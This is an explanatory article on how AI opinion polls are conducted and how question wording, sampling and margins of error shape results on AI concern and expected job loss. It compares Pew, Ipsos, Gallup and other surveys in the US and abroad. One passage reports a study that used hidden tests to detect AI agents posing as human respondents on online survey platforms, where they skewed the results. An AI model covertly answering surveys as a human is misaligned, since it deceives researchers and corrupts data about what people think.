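# Public opinion on AI risk and job loss, and how question wording shapes it

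## How are polls about AI made, and what can they measure?

Public opinion on artificial intelligence (AI) covers what people expect the technology to do to their jobs, daily lives and safety, and what they want companies and governments to do about it. Nearly all the evidence comes from surveys, and most of it is recent. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a guide to this research from the Centre for the Governance of AI, draws on a database of 218 studies from 2014 to 2023. More than half of the surveys in it date from 2022 and 2023. About three quarters of the questions went only to people in the Global North, and Americans were the most studied group.

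Depending on the poll, the share of the public that fears AI ranges from a few percent to a large majority. Some of that spread reflects real differences between countries and years, but much of it comes from how pollsters find respondents and word questions. The usual effects of both are well known from decades of polling on other subjects.

### Who answers

A probability panel is a group of people whom a pollster recruits at random from the whole population and surveys repeatedly. Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American institute, runs one of the best known, the American Trends Panel. According to Pew's *Q&A* on threats to polling, staff write by post to a random selection of all US home addresses, and nobody can volunteer to join. Members take fewer than two surveys a month on average and receive about $11 for each survey.

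An opt-in panel consists of people who signed up themselves, often after seeing an advertisement that promised a reward. These panels are cheaper than probability samples, and most AI surveys use them or looser methods. Dreksler and colleagues compiled a database of 112 studies and found that 18% used probability samples, 39% recruited online with some effort to match the population, and 43% recruited online with no adjustment. Most of the database consists of academic papers, so these proportions reflect academic surveys more than newspaper polls.

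Both kinds of panel need weighting. If people under 30 make up 20% of adults but only 10% of a sample, the pollster counts each of their answers twice. Weighting can correct only for traits the pollster has measured. This matters for polls about AI, because people who take online surveys for money may well be more comfortable with technology than others of the same age and education. Weighting an opt-in sample can also mean estimating each person's chance of having joined it. OPRE (2024), a research office of the US government, calls that chance unknowable, so the correction rests on strong assumptions.

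The choice of method often matters little for the topline, the overall percentage giving each answer. Pew, which has no commercial reason to flatter opt-in panels, says the two methods may give similar results for all adults on a broad question. The errors are concentrated among young adults and in rare answers. Some people rush through surveys for the reward and tend to say yes to whatever they are asked. Dreksler and colleagues cite an estimate that 4 to 7% of opt-in respondents give bogus answers of this kind. So when 5% of an opt-in sample report some startling belief about AI, the true figure could be close to zero. Langer (2026), in *Opt-in Online Research*, lists several findings that were discredited in this way, including the claim that one in five young American adults think the Holocaust is a myth.

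Online polls can now misrepresent what humans think about AI if many of the respondents are AI agents. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey with hidden tests for AI, given on seven platforms. Between 6% and 41% of respondents failed the tests, depending on the platform, compared with 2.4% of people who took the survey in person. Some of those who failed may be humans who pasted in text. Respondents who failed rated the use of AI to fill in surveys as much more acceptable than others did, which raised the average rating on the platform with the highest failure rate. Once the researchers removed the flagged answers, the difference between that platform and the in-person group was no longer statistically significant.

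### The margin of error

The margin of error describes how far a poll's result might differ from the true figure because of chance in who was sampled. For a simple random sample of *n* people in which a share *p* gives some answer, the margin at the usual 95% confidence level is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). It is widest when *p* is one half, so pollsters normally quote the margin for that case. With 1,000 people, it is 1.96 × √(0.25/1,000) ≈ 0.031, or about 3 percentage points either way. If a pollster drew many such samples and put that margin around each result, about 95% of the ranges would contain the true figure.

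Doubling a poll's sample from 1,000 people to 2,000 reduces the margin of error by only about one percentage point, according to *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023), a guide from the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR). A subgroup of 200 people within the sample has a margin of nearly 7 points, so results on what young people or Republicans think about AI are less precise than results for the full sample.

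The difference between two poll results has a wider margin of error than either result alone. In a split-ballot experiment, random halves of a sample get different wordings of a question, so a gap in answers too large to be chance must come from the wording. If each half has 500 people, each result has a margin of 4.4 points, and the gap between them has a margin of √(4.4² + 4.4²), or about 6 points. A 4-point gap could easily be due to chance. A 30-point gap is almost five times the margin, so chance is not a sensible explanation. Weighting widens these margins somewhat, as Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error in election polls* explains, but even if it doubled the variance, the margin for the gap would only be about 9 points. The same arithmetic applies to trends, so a rise from 50% to 53% between two separate polls of 1,000 people could be due to chance.

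Strictly, all of this holds only for probability samples. Opt-in pollsters often print a "plus or minus" figure too, sometimes called a "credibility interval", but it depends on a model of what other samples might have looked like, and AAPOR urges caution with it. Opt-in sampling is less of a problem for split-ballot experiments than for toplines. Even in a self-selected panel, the pollster can assign wordings at random, so the gap between the results for each wording is a real effect among the people who answered. Its size in the whole population is less certain. Langer cites 2026 work by Pape and Price that found weaker wording effects in probability panels, where fewer respondents are inattentive. Since most AI surveys use other kinds of sample, some of the gaps in this literature are probably a bit too large.

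### How the question is put

The margin of error doesn't include the effect of question wording, which can be far larger. The standard example comes from the General Social Survey, a long-running American study. Since 1984, its interviewers have asked some randomly chosen respondents whether the country spends too much, too little or about the right amount on "welfare", and asked others the same question about "assistance to the poor". *Trends in National Spending Priorities, 1973-2018* (Smith and Son, 2019) reports that in 2018, 23.6% said "too little" about welfare and 73.2% said it about assistance to the poor. The gap was almost 50 points that year and has been at least 38 in every round since 1984.

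Smith, in *That Which We Call Welfare by Any Other Name Would Smell Sweeter*, tested a common explanation for why the gap was so large, that "welfare" is a code word for race, and found that answers to both versions tracked racial attitudes about equally. The "welfare" answers differed in being linked to complaints about high taxes, which suggested that the word brings waste and abuse to mind. Smith warned that someone who saw only the "welfare" figures would think Americans callous, while someone who saw only the other set might think that ending poverty was their greatest concern. The two phrases do name different things, a set of programmes and a group of people, and the same will be true of many AI questions that look interchangeable.

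The simplest form of poll question asks people whether they agree with a statement, for instance that AI will do more harm than good. This invites acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* notes that less educated and less informed respondents do this more. *Acquiescence bias inflates estimates of conspiratorial beliefs and political misperceptions* shows that it can distort both how common a belief appears and which other beliefs seem to go with it. An agree-disagree question is therefore likely to overstate agreement, whether the statement is favorable to AI or critical of it.

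The usual remedy for people's tendency to agree with whatever statement they are given is to have them pick the nearer of two opposing statements. But the pollster still has to write both statements, and small changes to one of them change people's answers. In January 2002, Pew Research Center asked whether President Bush should focus on domestic or foreign policy, and 52% chose domestic policy while 34% chose foreign policy. When "the war on terrorism" replaced "foreign policy", 33% chose domestic policy and 52% chose the war on terrorism. Leaving out a middle option also matters. In a British survey that Dreksler and colleagues describe, 43% said AI's risks and benefits were equal, 28% thought the risks were greater, and 14% thought the benefits were greater. Without the 43%, the results would suggest that the public was pessimistic by two to one.

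A trade-off question makes respondents choose between two goods, such as safety and speed of development, or accept a drawback in return for a benefit. Mentioning a drawback reduces support, often steeply. In January 2003, 68% of Americans favoured military action in Iraq to end Saddam Hussein's rule, but only 43% did when the question added that US forces might suffer thousands of casualties. The lower figure measures support when people have the casualties in mind, and it is no more the "real" level of support than the higher one. Similarly, a poll on AI regulation that mentions no drawbacks will tend to find more support than one that does.

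Another problem is that when a poll lists possible answers, people tend to choose from the list. After the 2008 election, Pew Research Center asked voters which issue had mattered most to their choice. Given five options, 58% picked the economy. When the question was open-ended, so that people answered in their own words, 35% named the economy and 43% gave an answer that was not among the five. AI will likewise look more important on a list than in answers people volunteer. In online surveys, people also choose options near the top of a list more often. An option can also stand out because of its tone. *Accidentally Leading Respondents*, an essay by a pollster, discusses a poll of people who had voted for Biden in 2020 but not for Harris in 2024. The poll listed "Ending Israel's violence in Gaza" alongside bland options such as "The economy" and "Healthcare". The Gaza option came first with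 29%, and the essay argues that respondents could tell from its stronger language which answer the sponsor hoped for.

Earlier questions in a poll can also affect the answers to later ones. In December 2008, 78% of Americans told Pew they were dissatisfied with the state of the country, but 88% said so when the question came right after one about George W. Bush's performance. An AI poll that opens with deepfakes and job losses will probably get gloomier answers to its general questions than one that opens with medicine.

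### Do people have opinions on AI to report?

Effects this large raise an old dispute about what polls measure. In the 1960s the political scientist Philip Converse studied interviews in which the same Americans answered the same questions several times over four years. Many people changed sides from one interview to the next, with no visible pattern. Converse concluded that on many issues a large part of the public held no opinion and more or less picked an answer at random. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

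Zaller and Feldman (1992) argue in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* that most people lack ready-made opinions but that their survey answers still carry information. In their account, people hold many considerations, some of them conflicting, and build an answer from whichever come to mind. Someone may think that chatbots are handy for homework and also that they will put a cousin out of work. The wording, the previous question and last week's news all affect which thought comes to mind first. Other scholars attribute much of the instability in answers to poor measurement, because single questions are imprecise and averaging several gives steadier results.

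The welfare experiment counts against the purest version of Converse's view, in which people answer at random. Such people would support "welfare" as often as "assistance to the poor". Some answers are random, though. Dreksler and colleagues mention that in 2022, 12% of respondents told the polling firm Ipsos that they knew at least a fair amount about a politician who did not exist.

The two explanations have different implications for AI polls. If many answers are non-attitudes, then a topline result on, say, licences for AI developers includes many guesses, which pull it towards an even split, and the remedy is to offer "not sure". Only 11% of the survey questions in the database that Dreksler and colleagues used, which a Purdue University laboratory built with partners at other universities, offered that option. If people assemble answers on the spot, "not sure" helps less, and comparing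 results across several wordings is more informative than relying on any single result, because the comparison shows which considerations move people. The second explanation seems to fit AI better, because most people have heard of AI but few have studied AI policy. It will not fit everyone, however. Zaller later acknowledged attitudes that the theory had overlooked and that leaders find harder to shape, including those of "issue publics", minorities who follow one subject closely. People whose work AI is already changing may be becoming an issue public.

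Even a settled opinion does not reliably predict behaviour. Dreksler and colleagues cite research in which people were consistently less willing to use autonomous AI applications themselves than to support them as policy. A strong answer also does not show salience, which is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues.

### Who runs the polls

Independent institutes such as Pew and NORC, the Chicago organisation that runs the General Social Survey, tend to use probability samples and to repeat questions over time. Pew publishes the exact wording and order of its questions with every report. Media pollsters such as YouGov and Morning Consult mostly use opt-in panels and work faster, so they are often the only source of polling on last week's news. Governments and AI companies also run surveys. The companies have an interest in how the public sees their products and in what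 lawmakers believe the public wants.

Groups with a stake in the result also commission or run polls, known as advocacy polls. Groups that want AI slowed down publish them, and so do groups that want less regulation. In 2024, supporters and opponents of SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, could both point to polls in their favour. Dreksler and colleagues warn that sponsors may publish only the results that suit them. Their evidence comes from medicine, where industry funding is associated with pro-industry conclusions; nobody seems to have measured the effect in AI polls. Sponsors can also slant a poll without meaning to, because campaigners get used to their own vocabulary. *Accidentally Leading Respondents* describes how hard it can be to talk a client out of putting that vocabulary in the questionnaire. The essay advises readers to look up the original question and ask whether a respondent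 could have guessed the question writer's views.

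## Do people feel good or bad about AI overall?

About half of Americans are more concerned than excited about AI, and about one in ten are more excited than concerned. These figures come from a question that Pew Research Center has asked its American Trends Panel six times since 2021, which is whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In the latest round, in June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults, with a margin of error of 1.8 points. The age figures below come from *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026).

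| Survey | More concerned (%) | Equally both (%) | More excited (%) | More concerned, ages 18–29 (%) | More concerned, ages 50–64 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37 | 45 | 18 | 31 | 41 |
| December 2022 | 38 | 46 | 15 | 29 | 43 |
| July–August 2023 | 52 | 36 | 10 | 42 | 59 |
| August 2024 | 51 | 38 | 11 | 39 | 56 |
| June 2025 | 50 | 38 | 10 | 47 | 52 |
| June 2026 | 52 | 37 | 9 | 55 | 47 |

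Nearly all of the rise happened in less than eight months, between December 2022 and the summer of 2023. Pew's 2021 question was worded differently and began with a short definition of AI, but the questions before and after the jump were identical, so wording can't explain it. The obvious candidate is OpenAI's release of ChatGPT, about two weeks before the December 2022 survey. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) also reports one sudden shift in its international series, between 2022 and 2023, and little change since. Neither series can show that ChatGPT was the cause.

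The overall figure has hardly moved since 2023 because opposite shifts among age groups offset each other. Concern rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 among people aged 50 to 64. Even if each group had only 400 respondents a year, the margin of error on such a change would be about 7 points, so neither shift looks like chance. Excitement among adults under 30 has fallen from 25% in 2021 to 11%.

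Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), a survey with Bentley University, shows the same shift among young people, with 47% of adults under 30 thinking AI did more harm than good, up from 27% in 2024. Gallup and Pew also both found young people much more likely than before to expect AI to cut jobs, which may partly explain the shift. The two series differ for adults as a whole. Gallup's "more harm" figure fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025 and then returned to 39%, while Pew's concern figure stayed level.

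People are more pessimistic about AI's effect on society than about its effect on themselves. In February 2026, Pew Research Center asked 5,119 adults what effect AI would have over the next 20 years (*Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). For society, 40% expected a negative effect and 16% a positive one. For themselves, 31% expected a negative effect and 23% a positive one. More people were unsure about the effect on themselves (19%) than on society (13%). Adults under 30 were the most pessimistic, with 48% expecting a negative effect on society and 37% expecting one on themselves.

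Growing familiarity with AI also hasn't made people more positive about it so far. About half of American adults now use chatbots, up from a third in 2024, when the survey question was slightly different. In the February survey, 30% of all adults thought chatbots helped their productivity and 5% thought they hurt it. Many people evidently find the tools useful but still don't like where AI is going.

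### Why other polls look milder

In 2025, Pew found more concern than excitement about AI, by 50% to 10%. That same year, Ipsos found Americans almost evenly split, with 42% agreeing that "products and services using artificial intelligence have more benefits than drawbacks" and 41% disagreeing. *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, by the research firm Second Raven, compares these results and points out that journalists and policymakers cite both as if they measured the same thing.

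The Pew and Ipsos results don't contradict each other, because Pew asked how people felt about AI and Ipsos asked whether its benefits outweighed its drawbacks. Ipsos's own data are the best evidence of this. In its 2025 survey, 42% of Americans said the benefits were greater, while 64% agreed that AI products and services made them nervous, according to the past results in Ipsos (2026). At least 6% must therefore have held both views. Since a large part of the contrast between Pew and Ipsos appears within this single sample, it needn't come from the two pollsters reaching different kinds of people.

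Answers also depend on which aspect of AI the question covers. "Products and services" suggests things a person has chosen to use, whereas Pew's "increased use in daily life" covers AI that other people and companies bring in, wanted or not. When Ipsos asked Americans about AI's effect on society, its results looked much more like Pew's. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* reports that 35% called the effect negative, 10% called it positive, and most called it mixed. When Gallup asked whether AI does more harm or good, 39% said harm, 9% said good, and 52% said equal amounts of each. Across the three pollsters, the clearly positive share is 9 or 10%, while the negative share ranges from 35% to 52% and is lower where more people choose the middle answer.

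Acquiescence probably raised the 42% figure a little, but it will also have raised the 64% figure for nervousness, so it doesn't explain the gap between them. The even split had ended by spring 2026, when 38% of Americans agreed that AI products brought more benefits than drawbacks and 48% disagreed.

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises charities and funders, got the mildest result of all. For its Pulse survey, it asked about 5,600 American adults between February and April 2025 how much they worried about AI's impact on their lives and on society. Of these, 37% answered "only a little bit" and 19% "not at all", so 56% had little or no worry. Around the same time, half of Americans told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI.

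These results are compatible because Pew's question measures the balance between concern and enthusiasm, while Pulse measures how strongly people worry. Someone with a faint unease about AI and no enthusiasm for it would fall into both Pew's concerned half and the 56% in the Pulse survey who worry little. Another 29% in the Pulse survey worried "a fair amount", and only about 15% worried more than that. The Pulse scale is therefore more useful for estimating how many Americans are seriously troubled by AI, and Pew's question for finding which way the public leans.

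Worry on this scale has grown slowly. Rethink Priorities compared its samples by how often a randomly chosen person from one year would report more worry than a randomly chosen person from another, so 50% means no change. The result was 59% when comparing 2025 with April 2023, but only 51% when comparing 2025 with 2024. Most of the increase therefore came before late 2024, as it did in the Pew series.

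Respondents reported little worry about AI but still tended to agree with criticisms of it. Rethink Priorities asked about half of them to rate several statements about AI on a scale from −3 to +3. A statement that AI poses significant danger averaged 1.2, and one about ethical problems such as bias and privacy violations averaged 1.4. A statement in favour of accelerating AI averaged −0.3. A tendency to agree with any statement would have raised all three averages, so it can't explain why the critical statements scored higher. Many people seem to accept that AI is dangerous without worrying about it much day to day.

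Americans tend to express mixed feelings about AI when they answer in their own words. Slingshot Strategies recorded 1,087 adults talking about how they felt about AI for *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026). The firm classified the largest group, 33%, as "concerned but mixed", though the exact share depends on how it defined its categories.

### What do people picture when they hear "AI"?

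Besides comparing the Pew and Ipsos figures, Second Raven put the Ipsos statement to a census-matched sample of 500 American adults on October 30, 2025. An AI interviewer then asked them what they had pictured when answering. Most had thought of generative tools like ChatGPT or Gemini. Others had thought of virtual assistants, search algorithms, fitness trackers or medical tools, and some had pictured abstract or futuristic AI unconnected with anything they used.

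The respondents also differed in whose benefits and drawbacks they counted. Most considered only their own experience, such as whether AI helped them find information, get work done or save time. The other 36% considered at least some effects on society. They mentioned job losses most often, followed closely by privacy and surveillance, and several feared that large companies would take most of the gains. They also repeatedly mentioned misinformation and election manipulation.

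These two groups gave very different answers. Among people who reasoned only about themselves, 62% thought the benefits were greater and 10% disagreed. Among those who considered society, 31% thought the benefits were greater and 39% disagreed. The smaller group had about 180 people, so the 31-point gap in agreement has a margin of error of roughly 9 points, and chance is not a plausible explanation.

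Second Raven's study does not establish that thinking about society made people more negative. The firm writes that the outcomes were "determined entirely" by what respondents had in mind, but it did not randomly assign people to think about society or about themselves. People who already disliked AI may simply have mentioned social harms when the interviewer asked them to explain their answer. The firm also sells interviews of this kind, so it has an interest in showing that ordinary polls miss something. Its overall result was not very close to the Ipsos result it set out to explain. Second Raven found 50% agreeing and 20% disagreeing, while Ipsos found 42% and 41%, which suggests that the samples or the answer options differed.

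Pew's February 2026 survey is a useful check because Pew asked explicitly about both society and the respondent. Opinion was 24 points net negative for society and 8 points net negative for oneself, a difference of 16 points. The corresponding difference between Second Raven's two groups is 60 points. The two are not strictly comparable, because Pew asked about the next 20 years and Second Raven asked about today's products. Still, the distinction between self and society seems real, and the size of the reversal in the interviews is probably due in large part to who ended up in which group.

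Gallup reached similar conclusions about what people picture as AI through 48 test interviews in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom, held before it launched a worldwide survey on AI with Microsoft. Lau and Nugroho, in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, report that participants generally took AI to mean chatbots and often left out search tools, smart home devices and business systems. Some South Africans used "ChatGPT" as the word for AI in general. An abstract definition of AI confused people more than it helped, so Gallup's final version lists common uses and names particular tools.

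Participants also resisted choosing between "hopeful" and "worried". A woman in India said she was 70% hopeful and 30% worried, and a participant in the UK was not worried personally but feared for people early in their careers. Gallup replaced the choice with separate yes-or-no questions about each feeling. Forty-eight interviews can't show how common these reactions are, but they suggest that Pew's "equally both" group contains many people with two definite feelings as well as people with none.

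What people picture when they hear "AI" has changed within a few years. In an experiment from before ChatGPT, Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *General attitudes toward AI*, randomly assigned 2,000 Americans one of four terms: artificial intelligence, automation, machine learning or robotics. Respondents then picked which of ten applications used that technology. All ten used AI or machine learning. Of the people given the term "AI", 64% picked social robots, 63% virtual assistants and 56% driverless cars, but fewer than half picked Google Search, Google Translate, Facebook photo tagging or film recommendations. Inattention explains some of this, since people who took the survey too quickly or too slowly picked fewer applications. People may also stop calling something AI once it is commonplace.

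The choice of term changed which applications people picked in nine of the ten cases, all except social robots, but it did not necessarily change their attitudes. In a separate split-ballot experiment in the same study, respondents judged whether "AI", "robots" or "AI and robots" required careful management. More than eight in ten agreed with each wording, and the differences were not statistically significant. This is weak evidence that the term never matters, because almost nobody objects to careful management. A more divisive statement would have been a harder test.

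Zhang and Dafoe also cite a 2018 poll by Northeastern University and Gallup in which 77% of Americans expected AI's effect on work and life over ten years to be mostly or very positive, while 23% expected it to be negative. Opinion has become more negative since then, but the 2018 figures include no neutral group, so comparing them with today's overstates the change.

### How other countries compare

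Americans are among the most negative people in the world about AI. Ipsos surveyed 23,532 adults under 75 in 32 countries in March and April 2026, and the results for ten of those countries show how widely opinions vary.

| Country | More benefits than drawbacks (% agree) | Makes me nervous (% agree) | Makes me excited (% agree) |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 85 | 40 | 83 |
| India | 80 | 63 | 79 |
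| South Korea | 67 | 40 | 74 |
| Brazil | 56 | 41 | 52 |
| Italy | 53 | 45 | 47 |
| Japan | 50 | 31 | 47 |
| United States | 38 | 64 | 33 |
| Great Britain | 38 | 62 | 29 |
| Germany | 37 | 41 | 37 |
| Canada | 34 | 67 | 26 |
| 32-country average | 55 | 50 | 51 |

Countries differ more in excitement than in nervousness. The share of people who are excited ranges from 26% in Canada to 83% in China, while the share who are nervous ranges from 30% in Israel to 67% in Canada and Australia. Indians are about as nervous as Americans and more than twice as likely to be excited. Germans are not especially nervous, but few are excited. Rich English-speaking countries stand out for their high nervousness and low excitement.

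Pew's latest international survey covers 37 countries. It interviewed more than 50,000 people between February and June 2026, according to The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026). Concern is especially widespread in high-income countries, according to *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert et al., 2026). The highest shares of people "more concerned than excited" were 53% in Australia, 52% in the United States and Brazil, and 50% in Canada, according to APN's *Люди по всему миру рассказали, чего они ожидают от ИИ* (2026), a Russian news report on the survey. Excitement exceeded concern in only a few places, including Ghana, Nigeria, Israel and South Korea. Where concern has grown in recent years, young people account for much of the growth, notably in Poland, Sweden, Brazil, Japan and Australia.

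Surveys by Pew Research Center and Ipsos agree about the English-speaking countries but disagree about some others. Brazil is near the top of Pew's list for concern, yet Brazilians in the Ipsos survey were less nervous than average. One likely reason is that Ipsos interviews mostly online, which in middle-income countries tends to reach people who are more urban and better educated than the population as a whole. That can't fully explain the difference, because Italy shows a similar mismatch and most Italians are online. Pew found about half of Italians mainly concerned in its 2025 survey of 25 countries. The form of the question matters too. In South Korea, 74% told Ipsos that AI products excited them, but only 21% told Pew that they were more excited than concerned. Many South Koreans evidently feel both, which puts them in the middle on Pew's question.

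In September 2026 this difference produced two apparently contradictory headlines within a week. Pew announced that more people worldwide expected AI to destroy jobs than to create them, and most of the countries it surveyed leaned towards concern. Gallup then reported that in 34 of 37 countries, more adults expressed positive feelings about AI than negative ones, according to Chalfant (2026), in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*. In 25 countries, most of the adults who had heard of AI thought it would improve their daily lives. That last figure excludes people who had not heard of AI, and the phrase "daily lives" makes respondents think about their own lives, which people are most optimistic about. Even so, Diego-Rosell (2026), in *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*, notes high levels of worry in Western countries, so the ranking of countries is much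 the same as Pew's, though the overall mood looks different.

The reason people in richer countries are gloomier about AI is not settled. Economics Observatory's *Who trusts AI*, an analysis of Pew's 2025 data, finds a striking link with national income, but the least sceptical countries (South Korea, India, Israel and Nigeria) have little in common. GZERO Media (2026), reporting on another international poll in which the United States and Canada were the most negative, links pessimism in advanced economies to fears for white-collar and entry-level jobs. Ipsos suggests that people in some countries want to protect the status quo, while people elsewhere hope that technology will change their position. It found that excitement about AI is correlated with the belief that AI will improve the national economy, which is consistent with this explanation but also with several others.

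Ipsos found that within countries, people with higher incomes were the least nervous about AI and the most positive, so having money does not in itself seem to make people pessimistic. Zhang and Dafoe had found the same pattern in the United States, where 59% of people with household incomes above $100,000 supported developing AI, compared with 33% of those below $30,000.

Optimism outside the rich countries may also be less secure than it looked a year ago. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that the global share of Ipsos respondents who saw more benefits than drawbacks rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025. In 2026 the average was back at 55%. Ipsos changes its list of countries from year to year, so the averages are only roughly comparable, but agreement fell in 17 of the 28 countries it surveyed in both 2025 and 2026.

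## How many people expect AI to take jobs?

About seven in ten Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country. In June 2026, Pew Research Center asked what AI would lead to in the United States over the next 20 years, and 71% answered "fewer jobs", up from 64% in August 2024. Only 5% expected more jobs, the same as in 2024. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone survey of 1,397 adults in March, found that 70% expected advances in AI to reduce job opportunities, up from 56% eleven months earlier. Both increases are too large to be due to chance.

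The two polls differ more when people without an opinion are excluded. Pew offers "not sure" as an answer, and 14% chose it, while only 5% of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no opinion. Among the rest, 83% in Pew's survey and 74% in Quinnipiac's expected fewer jobs. A likely reason is that Pew asks about the next 20 years while Quinnipiac mentions no period, so some of its respondents may have been thinking only of the next few years.

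The share of optimists varies much more between polls. Napolitan News (2025) reported a December 2025 poll in which 27% of voters thought AI would create more jobs than it eliminated over the long term, about five times Pew's figure. Another 49% thought it would not, and 24% were not sure. Those answers add up to 100%, so voters apparently could not say AI would make little difference, an option that 10% chose in Pew's survey and 18% in Quinnipiac's. The missing option can explain only part of the gap, and the phrase "over the long term" may also have raised the share of optimists.

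In the same Napolitan poll, 77% said they were concerned that AI would take jobs, so at least 28% of voters were concerned about job losses but did not predict that losses would outnumber gains. People can be concerned about something even if they think it will probably turn out fine.

Americans who expect AI to cut jobs don't necessarily expect it to hurt the economy. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports on an online survey of more than 7,300 adults by the polling firm CivicScience in October 2026. Positive answers outnumbered negative ones by 10 points on whether AI would speed up economic growth, but negative answers led by about 30 points on whether it would create more jobs. Berkowitz reads this as a gap between what people expect for everyone and what they expect for individuals, but both survey items are about the country, and questions about people's own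 jobs get very different answers.

### Worry about one's own job

Most American workers do not worry about losing their jobs to technology, but 27% do, according to *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026). That is seven points higher than in 2025 and about double the 13% recorded in 2017. Interviewers asked workers whether they were "worried or not worried" about each of several things "happening to you, personally, in the near future", including "that your job will become obsolete because of technology" (Gallup, 2023). The question does not mention AI, though most people now presumably think of AI when they hear it.

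The rise from 2025 to 2026 is only slightly larger than chance would explain. Gallup asked 491 workers the question in 2023, and if the 2025 and 2026 samples were about that size, the change between them has a margin of error of roughly 6 points. The rise since 2017 is much less likely to be due to chance.

Worry has also spread among college graduates. The share of U.S. workers who fear that technology will make their jobs obsolete rose from 15% to 22% between 2021 and 2023, and Gallup's *More U.S. Workers Fear Technology Making Their Jobs Obsolete* (2023) attributes almost all of that increase to college graduates, whose figure rose from 8% to 20%. The figure for other workers stayed at about 24%. The 2026 increase occurred in both groups, according to Bernama's *Lebih suku pekerja AS bimbang hilang pekerjaan akibat kemajuan teknologi* (2026), a Malaysian news report on the survey.

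Gallup also asks workers about other job worries. In the 2026 survey, 33% of respondents worried that their employer would cut their benefits and 24% worried about being laid off, according to the Russian state news agency Sputnik (2026). The 27% who worried about technology falls between these figures, and is nearly as high as the 31% who worried about layoffs in August 2009, after the financial crisis.

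Quinnipiac asks a similar question that mentions AI by name. In March 2026, 30% of employed Americans were very or somewhat concerned that AI might make their jobs obsolete, and 48% were not concerned at all. The share concerned was 24% in May 2023 and 21% in April 2025 (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), so nearly all of the increase came in the past year, as in Gallup's series.

### Why people fear more for the country than for themselves

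In Quinnipiac's survey, the share of people who expect AI to reduce job opportunities nationally is about 40 points higher than the share who worry about their own jobs, even though the same people answered both questions. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) had already made this gap its headline. Among people with jobs, 71% of white-collar workers and 73% of blue-collar workers expected fewer opportunities, so the gap is not just a difference between people with jobs and people without.

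One explanation is that people are too optimistic about themselves. Tamilla Triantoro, a business professor at Quinnipiac, said people seemed more willing to predict a tougher job market than to imagine losing out in it. Many can also name a reason why AI would not take their own jobs. For *Where Americans Stand on AI and the Workforce* (2026), Change Research collected written answers from nearly 1,000 voters about how people should earn a living if AI keeps doing more of the work. The most common theme was work that needs human contact, such as nursing, teaching and therapy, and many others recommended the skilled trades. One electrician expected to be safe for 10 to 20 years, but not permanently.

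Many people who work in supposedly safe fields expect AI to cut jobs there. In a Pennsylvania survey by Emerson College Polling, 59% of healthcare workers thought AI would reduce jobs in their own industry, as did 64% of people in finance, insurance or real estate and 44% in manufacturing. Results for single industries in one state are imprecise, but they suggest that worry drops sharply between questions about "my industry" and questions about "my job". Many workers seem to expect cuts in their industry but still expect to keep their own jobs.

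Most people who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs but not to take their own may well be right. If AI eliminated one job in ten, there would be fewer jobs, but nine workers in ten would keep theirs. Employers can also reduce job opportunities without dismissing anyone, by hiring fewer people. And someone who expects losses over 20 years may plan to retire before then. The gap between the two answers is therefore not, by itself, evidence that people are deceiving themselves. To show that, a researcher would need to know how likely each worker was to lose a job, and nobody knows that yet.

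News coverage is another possible cause. People know their own workplace firsthand but learn about the national job market largely from the media, where AI layoffs are newsworthy. These polls can't test that idea. Experiments in which people read news about job losses are a better guide. The recent trend suggests that people's confidence about their own jobs can change. Between April 2025 and March 2026, Quinnipiac's national figure rose by a quarter, while its own-job figure started much lower and rose by more than 40%.

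### Why one poll found 70% and another 27%

In June, The Center Square's *Poll* (2026) found that 70% of the Americans it surveyed were at least somewhat concerned that AI could replace their jobs. Gallup's figure two months later was 27%, less than half of that. The two surveys differed in the answer choices they offered, whom they asked and what they asked about.

The answer scale explains little of the gap. The Center Square combined the people who were "very concerned" (36%) and "somewhat concerned" (34%), while Gallup's workers had to choose between "worried" and "not worried". Someone mildly concerned might well choose "not worried". But Quinnipiac's question about workers' own jobs also had four answers, from "very concerned" to "not concerned at all", and its result was 30%. Together, using a finer scale and naming AI instead of technology therefore seem to add only a few points.

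The mix of respondents matters more. Gallup asked only people with jobs, whereas the Center Square poll covered 2,585 registered voters, including retired people. But this can't explain the whole gap either. If 60% of those voters had jobs and, as in Quinnipiac's survey, 30% of the workers were concerned about their own jobs, concerned workers would make up 18% of the sample. Even if every voter without a job was also concerned, the total would be only 58%.

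Most of the remaining difference probably comes from whose jobs the question covered. The Center Square's article does not quote the question, but it describes 72% of voters aged 65 and over as concerned about AI replacing "their jobs or those of others in the community". If the question included other people's jobs, a retired voter with a working neighbour could sensibly say yes. The results by age support this reading, since retired people should be the least worried about losing their own jobs. In The Center Square's article, concern was slightly lower among voters under 30, at 66%, than among those aged 65 and over. In the Gallup survey, as reported by Sputnik, 34% of people aged 18 to 44 were worried, compared with 19% of those aged 45 and over.

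The Center Square figure is close to the share of Americans who expect fewer jobs nationally, and it probably reflects much the same opinion. But the outlet summarized it in its newsletter as *Most Americans concerned AI could take their jobs, poll finds*, which mentions only people's own jobs.

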